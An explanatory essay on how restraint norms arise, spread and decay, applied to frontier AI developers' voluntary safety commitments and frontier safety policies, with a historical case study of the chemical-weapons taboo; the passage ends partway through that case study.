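# How restraint norms among frontier AI developers and states emerge, spread or collapse

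## What a restraint norm is, and which AI commitments might become one

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that actors of a certain kind will not do something they are able to do and might gain from. The best-known examples concern weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several nuclear-armed states have fought wars. Political scientists have studied such norms closely since the 1990s, mostly among states. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public promises of a similar kind. They have said they will test their models for dangerous abilities, publish the results and, in the extreme case, not build or release a model whose risks they cannot control.

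### What sets a norm apart

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and most later work uses this definition. *What Isn't a Norm?* (Jurkovich, 2019) breaks it into an actor, an action expected of that actor, and a sense that the actor ought to comply. A community has to share all three in enough detail that people can identify a violator. Almost everyone agrees that "nobody should have to live on the streets", but when someone does sleep on the street, no particular person or agency has violated a norm. Jurkovich calls such a statement a moral principle, and "AI should be safe" is another example.

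The "ought" must also be an obligation. Jurkovich counts giving to charity as an optional good deed because it earns praise, but in most circles nobody shames a person who does not give.

Restraint looks much the same from the outside whatever causes it. A company might train a powerful model and never release it because a statute forbids the release, because a government has threatened to retaliate, because the model costs so much to run that nobody would buy it, or because the company's staff and peers believe that responsible developers do not release such models. Only the last reason involves a norm, though all four can operate together.

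Laws and norms often overlap, but either can exist without the other. Jurkovich recalls a college dormitory where students streamed films without paying, which was illegal but embarrassed no one. Similarly, the United States has ratified the UN convention against torture, yet in a 2016 Reuters poll 63 percent of American respondents called torture "often" or "sometimes" justified. Conversely, Finnemore (2017) points out in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that many professional norms in computing began as best practices and only later became laws that the state could enforce.

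A deterrent threat works through fear of what a specific opponent will do in reply. That fear alone cannot explain nuclear restraint toward targets that could not hit back. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argued that deterrence is a wrong or incomplete explanation of why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. A taboo, in this literature, is a restraint norm so strong that actors hardly consider breaking it. In a later article, Tannenwald wrote that the nuclear taboo had reinforced deterrence and had also induced restraint where deterrence did not operate. Norms and threats overlap, since people who break norms get punished as well. They differ mainly in who does the punishing. An opponent retaliates to protect itself, whereas a norm can lead onlookers to punish a violation that did not harm them.

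Lack of interest can also explain why an actor holds back. An army that never builds a useless weapon isn't really showing restraint. This explanation is the hardest to rule out for AI, because a company can promise not to do something it never wanted to do, and nobody will be able to tell for years.

### Conduct, justification and sanction

Nobody can observe a shared expectation directly, so researchers infer it from three signs. First, the prohibited act is rare even though it is possible and useful. Second, those who do it anyway deny it, excuse it or hide it. Third, others punish or shame them.

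Conduct alone is weak evidence of a norm. If the only evidence is that states hold back, the norm cannot also explain why they hold back, so Finnemore and Sikkink insisted on measuring a norm separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain. They relied instead on how states justify their conduct. In the 1990s, the United States kept explaining why it had to continue using landmines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink argued that it would not have needed to do so without an emerging norm against landmines.

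Jurkovich disagrees, arguing that the reaction to a violation is both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm, and that justification is neither. People use the same moral language ("it was the right thing to do") to explain duties and optional good deeds, so their explanations can't show which of the two they are describing. This objection is sound when people are explaining something good they did. It is weaker in the landmine case, where a government was excusing a breach, because an actor with no obligation has little to excuse. Reactions are also an incomplete test, because when nobody breaks a rule there is no reaction to observe, which is consistent with either a very strong norm or no norm.

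The line at a bank or a train station shows all three signs. Anyone can walk to the front and save ten minutes, but few people do. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2017) notes that people keep to the line without the state enforcing it, even among strangers who will probably never meet again. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) observes that those who do cut in usually offer an excuse, such as being about to miss a flight or having "just a short question."

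In the 1980s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram and colleagues tested whether people sanction queue-jumpers by pushing into 129 lines at New York train stations, betting shops and other places (Jarrett, 2008, *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*). The intruder said only "Excuse me, I would like to get in here." PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008) reports that people in line threw the intruder out in 10 percent of trials, and that in about half of the trials nobody reacted, even with a dirty look. When two people pushed in together, the rate of objections rose to 91 percent. People were also far more likely to react to an intruder directly in front of them than to one several places ahead, though both delayed them equally.

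So even a norm that every adult in New York knew went unenforced half the time. A few unpunished violations do not show that a norm is absent, and enforcement depends a good deal on who is standing close enough to feel responsible. The norm also allows exceptions. Allon and Hanany cite a 1992 experiment in which customers objected more to illegitimate intrusions than to legitimate ones, so the working rule is closer to "do not cut in without a good reason," and people can argue about what a good reason is.

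Everyone in a bank line can see an intruder cut in, but when an AI company trains a dangerous model inside its own data centers, outsiders may learn of it late or never.

### Developers, employees, investors and governments

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies can afford to do this because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, data centers that use at least as much electricity as a town, and researchers with scarce skills. The company has to spend most of the money before it knows how good the model will be.

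Each of these companies has reason to fear being overtaken. Customers can easily switch to a better model, and the revenue and investment that fund the next model tend to follow them. Leads are short because ideas spread quickly between companies through publications and departing staff. Many in the industry also expect AI to speed up AI research, which could turn a small lead into a large one. A developer that holds back alone therefore bears all the losses from its caution, and a rival may still create the danger it hoped to avoid. A company that worries about safety can also use this reasoning to justify moving fast, by arguing that it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one.

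Employees, investors and governments can also push a developer toward restraint or away from it. Employees are hard to replace, and they can refuse work, resign or go to the press. Finnemore notes that professional norms spread largely through training and socialization, without law or coercion. In AI, engineers and researchers would most naturally spread them. Investors finance years of heavy spending and want a return on it. Governments can legislate, buy the product or call the companies to a summit. But they also compete with one another, and a state may see its companies' lead as a national asset.

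### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made a set of voluntary commitments, that is, public promises that no law compelled them to make or keep. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The text itself, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

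1. to have insiders and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behavior ("red-teaming"), covering among other things biological, chemical and cyber risks and a model's ability to copy itself;
2. to share information about risks and dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and insiders;
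4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks;
6. to publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
7. to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build and deploy frontier AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else released at the time. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the White House called them only a first step toward binding rules.

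Very little of this is restraint. The preamble describes a duty to make sure products are safe before they are released to the public, but the red-teaming promise sets no passing standard and has no rule for a model that does badly. The eighth promise commits companies to deploying AI. Several of the other promises match what a company would want anyway. Good red-teaming is essential to building successful products, according to the text. Most firms would also guard their most valuable trade secret without being asked.

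### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further. The governments of Britain and South Korea announced them at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Nine of the sixteen signers had already signed the White House list. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and xAI from the United States. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasized that the signers included companies from both the United States and China.

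*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) repeats the White House promises almost item by item, then adds eight numbered paragraphs on managing risk, accountability and transparency. Signers agree to assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to explain how they chose them, and to say in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. The actual restraint is in the fourth paragraph, which commits each company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

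That sentence has an actor, an action and an obligation, with no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead. The surrounding text is weaker. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate." Signers may change their approach if they publish their reasons. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The text provides for no inspector or penalty.

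### What a frontier safety policy contains

The signers promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Such a framework is now usually called a frontier safety policy. In it, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. This makes METR a norm entrepreneur, the usual term for a person or body that campaigns for a new norm. By METR's count, three of the signers had detailed policies before Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

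OpenAI's policy, for example, sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Under most policies, the developer likewise names a capability, tests for it and tightens protection as a model gets close to it. The policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

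The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares twelve published policies.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
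| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company gave itself a way to revise its policy, and a third of them (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) included no condition for halting development. All four had signed the Seoul text, in which they promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

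### Early norms, or statements that cost nothing

David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, described the Seoul commitments as the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish "global norms." Finnemore's account of norms is a reason for caution, because an announced rule becomes a norm only if others accept that it applies to them. The American government objected to commercial cyber espionage for years, but in Finnemore's view a norm began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 states signed on.

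The AI promises are beginning to meet that standard. They name the companies they bind, and some are specific enough for critics to identify a breach. Some of their content is also now law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But a promise to stop requires no sacrifice until a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards are not ready and a competitor is about to release. Until then, companies that intend to keep their word will publish the same documents and run the same tests as companies that don't. In one early case, four developers agreed at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, to open their systems to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms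 make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

These promises may be early norms, or they may be statements that require no sacrifice from the developers who made them. Telling which requires looking at what developers do when keeping a promise works against their interests, whether those who break one feel any need to explain themselves, and whether anyone punishes them for it.

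## Theories of how norms arise, spread, become habit and decay

Political scientists usually explain how a promise or an idea becomes a norm with the "life cycle" that Finnemore and Sikkink proposed in 1998 and illustrated mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war. In their model, a norm emerges, reaches a tipping point, spreads rapidly in a "cascade" and finally becomes a habit, which they call internalization. Different people promote the norm at each stage, and for different reasons.

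| Stage | Who acts | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and their organizations | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted the norm, international organizations, campaign networks | Desire for legitimacy, conformity and esteem | Praise, criticism and sanctions |
| Internalization | Professions and bureaucracies | Little conscious motive, since compliance is almost automatic | Training, routine and habit |

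### Emergence

Norm entrepreneurs start by persuading people that an accepted practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders at the time could treat captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince commanders that they could protect the wounded and still pursue their war aims.

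Much of the work of promoting a new norm is finding the right words. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they renamed it "female genital mutilation" and campaigned against it as violence against women. A new norm also has to displace an older one, so its supporters may have to break accepted standards of behavior, as suffragettes did when they smashed windows and refused to pay taxes.

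Norm entrepreneurs need an organization that gives them access to officials and the press. They usually also need governments to write the norm into international rules. Written rules define what counts as a violation and help states coordinate their response. Women's suffrage was an exception because it began to spread quickly before such rules existed.

### Tipping points and critical actors

A tipping point is the level of adoption after which others adopt mainly because so many already have. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that it rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. One of their two examples was women's suffrage, for which a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan put the threshold at 1930. By then, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, twenty states (roughly a third of the total) had given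 women the vote. Some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The other example was the landmine ban, which about a third of states supported shortly before the number doubled.

Two cases are weak evidence for a fraction, and Finnemore and Sikkink called the hypothesis tentative. They also acknowledged that nobody had explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. The suffrage study has better evidence of tipping. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but after 1930 countries did so without any pressure at home. Another possible cause of this change is the world war in the two decades after 1930, since several countries wrote new constitutions when it ended.

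Some states are critical actors, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose unless they adopt it. The first Geneva Convention, for example, could not have spread through Europe without France and Britain. A country that neither makes nor uses landmines is not critical to a ban on them. Moral standing can also make a state critical. Finnemore and Sikkink gave the example of South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support for the landmine treaty influenced other African states. A cascade does not need every critical state, however, and the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty.

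### Cascade and internalization

After the tipping point, states and organizations that support the norm put pressure on the rest. The Red Cross, for example, helped governments teach the Geneva rules to their soldiers, collected reports of violations and publicized them. Governments give in partly because their own citizens judge them by what other countries think. Governments also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. The evidence for this last motive comes from experiments on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that such findings are hard to extend to states.

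People have internalized a norm when they follow it from habit, law or professional routine and no longer debate it. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Much of this internalization happens through professional training, which can also lead people to resist a norm. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about fighting poverty and meeting basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

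### Which norms succeed, and objections to the model

Finnemore and Sikkink collected several conditions for a norm's success from other scholars. Jeffrey Legro and others had argued that clear, specific norms should do better than vague ones. A norm should also spread further if other states admire the ones that first hold it, and if it resembles norms people already accept. Wars and depressions help new norms by discrediting old ideas. Norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when the chain from cause to injury is short. That might explain why campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while many of the same people failed to spread temperance. Attitudes to drinking and smoking hardened later, when the damage to unborn children and bystanders became widely known.

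Most of these conditions come from campaigns that worked. Temperance is one of the few failures in the 1998 article. *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (Bloomfield, 2015) argued that researchers had favored the promoters of new norms and so had chosen a biased set of cases. To find out whether clarity helps, researchers would also need to count the clear norms that failed to spread.

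Tipping-point explanations can also be circular. If a researcher locates the tipping point by finding when adoption sped up, the tipping point cannot then explain why it sped up. To avoid this, Finnemore and Sikkink suggested using the number of ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. But negotiators choose that number, possibly for reasons unrelated to when other states will follow.

Finally, Finnemore and Sikkink said that many norms never reach a tipping point, but they did not describe how an internalized norm might be lost. The political scientist Charli Carpenter observed in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) that their life cycle does not include death.

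### How norms decay

Norm decay is the weakening or disappearance of a norm through violation, reinterpretation or withdrawal. In *Norm regress*, McKeown (2007) studied a case in which the decay began with one of the norm's main champions. The United States had helped draft the treaties against torture, but after September 11, 2001, members of the Bush administration reinterpreted the country's obligations and presented torture as a necessary weapon against terrorism. McKeown called them norm revisionists. Like norm entrepreneurs, they reframed an issue and won over an audience, but to loosen a prohibition. McKeown concluded that the norm had lost its legitimacy inside the United States, and warned that more torture by liberal states could destroy its legitimacy internationally.

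Carpenter was not convinced, because McKeown relied heavily on the apathy of the American public and had little evidence about other governments. Schmidt and Sikkink's *Breaking the Ban?* (2019) later supplied some. The international norm against torture survived the challenge from the United States. States went on ratifying the treaties against it, and none withdrew. When others tried to join the UN convention with reservations that undermined it, twenty-six countries formally objected, which few had done before 2000. But the roughly forty governments that had helped the CIA run its secret detention program appear to have committed more human rights abuses afterward, especially where domestic legal protections were weak.

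Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, argue that norms disappear when nobody penalizes the first violators and others copy them. Their 2016 paper, *Norm challenges and norm death*, uses six cases to examine why some norms disappear while others only shrink. A challenge succeeds when the challengers are stronger than the defenders. After a successful challenge, a precise norm in changing conditions dies because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable conditions survives with a narrower scope. Clarity therefore seems to help a norm spread but also to make it more likely to die when conditions change.

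Open dispute over a norm, which scholars call contestation, does not always harm it. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) expected a norm to become clearer when everyone accepts it but argues about whether it covers a given case (disputes over application), and to weaken when some say the norm itself is wrong (disputes over validity).

Their example of a dispute over application was the "responsibility to protect." In 2005 UN members agreed that every state must protect its people from genocide and other mass atrocities, and that other states must act if it fails. When Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a deadly storm, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, argued that this responsibility applied. Other governments disagreed, and the dispute established that natural disasters generally fall outside the norm.

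The ban on commercial whaling, by contrast, weakened. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped. Japan kept hunting under an exemption for scientific research and worked hard to argue that this was legal. During the 1990s, however, more and more governments attacked the ban itself, pointing out that some whale species were not endangered. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blamed American threats of sanctions and activists' attacks on whaling ships, which had turned whaling into a matter of national principle in countries where it had little economic importance. They also blamed the commission's lack of a body that could settle what its rules meant. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, though on a small scale. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed it as well.

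*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023), a later book by some of the same scholars, supports the distinction. It found that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their validity, or core claims, and to hold when the dispute is about application, as long as the dispute does not become permanent. In the recent cases, whether challengers moved on to attacking validity depended on how fair they thought international institutions were, while in the older cases it depended on the challengers' power.

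It can be hard to tell which kind of dispute is under way, because an opponent can present an attack on a norm as a question about its scope. Bush administration officials insisted that the United States did not torture, while government lawyers redefined torture to exclude the methods its interrogators wanted to use. Schmidt and Sikkink called this "covert validity contestation." Chafetz and Pozen (2019) saw the same danger to the unwritten norms of the American constitution. In their view, politicians who openly reject such norms do less harm than those who claim to comply while reinterpreting them in ways that gradually weaken the norms' force.

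*Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) argues that norms seldom die and can recover even from widespread violation. It reexamined four supposed deaths: the norms against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm of declaring war. It found that these norms had instead become obsolete or been modified or replaced. Some of the disagreement over whether norms die is about measurement. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) notes that scholars who define a norm's strength differently often reach competing conclusions. A restraint norm may survive in modified form but no longer provide the original restraint, if the new version permits the act that the old one ruled out.

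Norms also have organized opponents. Bloomfield called people who defend existing arrangements against a new norm "antipreneurs" and argued that they have underrated advantages when those arrangements are well established. They don't have to persuade anyone to change. In AI, companies already build more capable models as fast as they can, so opponents of restraint have this advantage.

### From 190 states to a handful of companies

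All of this theory is about governments, of which there are about 190. There are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so a third of them is two companies. That would hardly create the impression that everyone is adopting similar policies, which makes the one-third rule of little use for them.

The idea of a critical actor applies better to AI. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann pointed out that the whaling ban took hold without the support of a third of the world's states, because nearly every state that hunted whales had accepted it. In AI, every frontier developer is a critical actor, as the whaling states were. A holdout may also do more damage in AI than in other fields. Each country that gives up landmines saves lives even if the United States keeps them, but a promise never to build an uncontrollable AI system could fail because of a single company.

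A bigger problem is that norms can take decades to spread, as women's suffrage did when it took eighty years to reach its tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that norms were spreading faster by the late twentieth century, citing the norm against violence against women, which went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty years. Countries that gave women the vote early did not fall behind their neighbors as a result, but a frontier developer that holds back can lose its lead in months, long before praise and criticism could influence its rivals. The gravest harms from AI are also still predictions, and many steps separate a training run from a victim, so campaigners lack the short causal chain that helped other norms.

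A developer also writes and interprets its own safety policy and can change it alone, whereas a government cannot amend a treaty alone, and other states notice if it withdraws. Some revision is healthy, since nobody could have written good rules for these models at the first attempt. But restraint on whaling suffered because no neutral body interpreted the rules, and here the interpreter is the company that the rules are supposed to restrain. It can do what Chafetz and Pozen described without convincing anyone else.

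If Panke and Petersohn's findings hold for companies, precise promises are the least likely to survive. AI changes quickly, so a threshold written for one generation of models may look wrong, or merely expensive, by the next. Vague promises would be more likely to last, but they demand less of companies.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes how norms can spread between companies without a treaty or a campaign in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls this the "Race to the Top." A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. Some job candidates choose the company for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the firms they turned down why. "Almost without fail," he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He says customers and the media sometimes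 have a similar effect.

In the norm life cycle, Anthropic is the norm entrepreneur, and competition for staff takes the place of diplomatic pressure. This is plausible because researchers are so hard to replace, and it could work much faster than persuasion among states.

But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection of recruiting, and he runs the company it makes look good. He gives no figures and does not name the practices. Becoming "more interested" in a practice is also much less than adopting it. The mechanism probably works best for practices that candidates can see and rivals can copy fairly easily, such as publishing a safety policy or funding a research team. It is less likely to spread a practice like declining to train a more powerful model, since a rival might accept losing a few recruits in exchange for the lead. If most recruits prefer to work on the most capable model, the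 same competition pushes companies to move faster.

Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but, by being ahead, accelerates the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall. But the same essay proposes legislation, including limits on speed, so he evidently does not expect the race to the top to be enough.

### The normalization of deviance

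A company's standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. In *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, Bernstein, Glas and Laurence point out that practice can drift away from a norm that nobody openly challenges. In an earlier study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a dangerous form of this drift, which she called the normalization of deviance. People depart slightly from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard, from which they then depart again.

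Before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Seals had eroded on earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned each time, and NASA had come to treat those flights as evidence of safety. With the schedule already slipping, anyone who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The engineers lost the argument, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

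Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are open to the same process. They take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure:

- Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success gives false assurance.
- The division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers gradually lose their independence.

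They illustrate the last of these with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. They argue that frontier safety policies have the same defect, because the companies that write them also run the tests and decide whether their models have passed. Each time a company releases a model without a catastrophe, it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one.

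Normalization is an especially awkward way for a restraint norm to decay, because nobody argues against the rule and the people breaking it sincerely believe they are complying. They offer no excuses and receive no criticism, so two of the usual signs of a norm disappear. McKeown's revisionists, by contrast, argued their case, and defenders of the norm could answer them. Normalization could also weaken a safety policy while its wording stays the same.

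The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements from inside an AI company. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. Organizations that drift and then correct themselves rarely get a public inquiry, so the evidence comes from failures, whereas the life cycle was based mostly on successes. The comparison is also inexact, because NASA had mature procedures to drift away from, while AI companies are still developing theirs. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because without an established standard, whatever the industry currently does becomes the baseline.

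## Chemical weapons: what the historical record shows

Since 1899, governments have promised not to use poison gas. They have broken the promise in at least five wars, and each time the norm has survived in some form. This record makes gas a useful test of theories about how norms form and decay, although armies may also have had other reasons not to use it.

### A ban on a weapon nobody had

At a peace conference in The Hague in July 1899, governments agreed not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases." No army yet had such a shell. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* bound its signers only in wars among themselves and lapsed as soon as a non-signer joined the war. The American delegation rejected it, and the UK government joined only in August 1907. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, delegates accepted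 the ban largely because they did not think it would matter.

On April 22, 1915, the German army released 150 tons of chlorine at Ypres, in Belgium. The cloud left at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured, according to *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Schmaltz, Wolf and colleagues). The gas came from cylinders, so Germany had not broken the letter of a rule against gas shells. Germany also defended gas as no crueler than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Armies were soon using gas on all the major fronts.

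The declaration may still have slowed them a little. France at first forbade its troops to fire shells filled with phosgene, a deadlier gas than chlorine, and relented only when its position at Verdun looked critical in February 1916. The director of the French chemical services said in 1919 that France had held these shells back until Germany fired something comparably toxic, though he was an interested party speaking after the war.

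### Price's argument

The political scientist Richard Price, in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995), traced how people had talked about gas over the previous century to learn why it carries a moral stigma that most other new weapons do not. He used a method called "genealogy," which involves looking for the accidents and struggles behind a moral rule that later generations take for granted. He concluded that the effects of gas cannot explain the stigma by themselves. A prohibition already existed when the weapon appeared, so gas never became ordinary military equipment, and the way people talked about it set it further apart.

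Much of the alarming talk about gas came from people who wanted more of it. After the First World War, American and British chemical manufacturers exaggerated what gas could do because they were lobbying for tariffs, and the armies' gas departments did the same to avoid closure. High explosives had been far more destructive in the war, and soldiers could protect themselves better against gas than against other recent weapons. But in 1921 the New York Times ran a headline, based on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas made similar claims, so nobody corrected the exaggeration. The campaign backfired by turning the public against gas, and by 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was blaming the public's hostility on hysteria and propaganda.

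Later agreements then strengthened the prohibition by repeating it. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a complete ban on first use. Delegates agreed because they thought they were only restating the 1899 declaration and a clause in the Treaty of Versailles, which had itself cited earlier bans. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on June 17, 1925. According to Price and Tannenwald, the tradition of prohibiting gas had become the justification for continuing to prohibit it, even though the tradition began with a promise that its drafters considered unimportant.

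Price and Tannenwald think that governments would probably not have agreed on a ban in the 1920s without the Hague declaration, though nobody can test that. Some aversion also seems to predate the declaration. During the Crimean War, Britain turned down a proposal to use choking smoke because its effects seemed too horrible for an honorable army. The Hague conferences also banned poison without any real discussion, and some of the stigma against gas may have come from the stigma against poison.

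Even so, the Hague declaration is an encouraging precedent for AI companies' promises, many of which also required little sacrifice at the time. Later negotiators can treat such a promise as an existing rule. But the declaration failed its first serious test after sixteen years, and it took a world war to bring governments back to the subject.

### A promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. Most countries also joined with a reservation that it would no longer bind them toward any power that violated it. In practice they had promised not to use gas first, and they could keep stockpiles for retaliation.

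Some politicians still rejected any ban on gas. In the US Senate, David Reed argued that the protocol would force the United States to use bayonets and shrapnel against "the next savage race" it fought, instead of gas that would only blind people "for an hour or so." The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

Reed's phrase reflects another part of Price's argument, that restraint with gas had become a mark of a "civilized" nation. This made it harder for industrial powers to gas one another but gave everyone else less protection. When Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Italians argued that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilized nation. Other governments ignored reports that Japan was using gas in China. But in 1936, when there was only talk of using gas in the Spanish Civil War, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn both sides of the consequences.

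After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, many people expected it to be routine in the next European war. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its extermination camps, but no army in Europe regularly used it in battle during the Second World War.

### Fear, usefulness and unprepared armies

Historians usually give three reasons for this restraint: each side had threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were not ready to use it. Some add that gas had limited military value because it depended on the wind and was a burden to supply.

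Price and Tannenwald object that two of these reasons partly depend on the norm. Armies were unprepared in part because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. In Germany, for example, legal restraints helped keep chemical weapons a low priority. (Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on each military's culture.) Leaders also feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs or submarines, which were just as terrible. Price and Tannenwald say that deterrence theory cannot explain this difference.

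A comparison of conflicts helps to separate the explanations.

| Conflict | Could the other side reply in kind, or worse? | Gas used in battle? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | No | Yes |
| Germany against Britain and its allies, 1939–45 | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | No | No |
| United States in Korea, 1950–53 | No | No |
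| Iraq against Iran, 1980s | Hardly | Yes |
| Iraq against the American-led coalition, 1991 | Yes | No |

Five of the seven fit a simple theory of deterrence, in which armies use gas only on opponents who cannot retaliate. The 1991 case fits especially well. Iraq had gassed Iranians a few years earlier but did not use gas against the coalition, although an American military intelligence officer had expected the war to be chemical "probably from the very first hour." Price's account also explains why Ethiopians and Chinese were victims and Europeans were not, so most of these cases are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

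The Pacific war is the best evidence for the norm. Price and Tannenwald judge that the United States had no retaliation to fear from Japan, and that gas would have been "enormously effective" against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. President Roosevelt's firm opposition to gas was probably not the only reason for restraint, because the United States still did not use it after he died in April 1945, even though American propaganda had by then made the public readier to accept it. Korea was similar. Neither fear of retaliation nor doubts about the usefulness of gas easily explains the restraint in these two wars, but two cases are not many, and both involve restraint by the same country.

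The weakest of the rival explanations is that gas was useless. Armies repeatedly assessed it favorably, and American officials acknowledged in the 1920s that abolishing it would mean giving up "a material advantage." Limited usefulness might explain why armies with gas masks seldom used gas against each other, but it does not explain why the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves.

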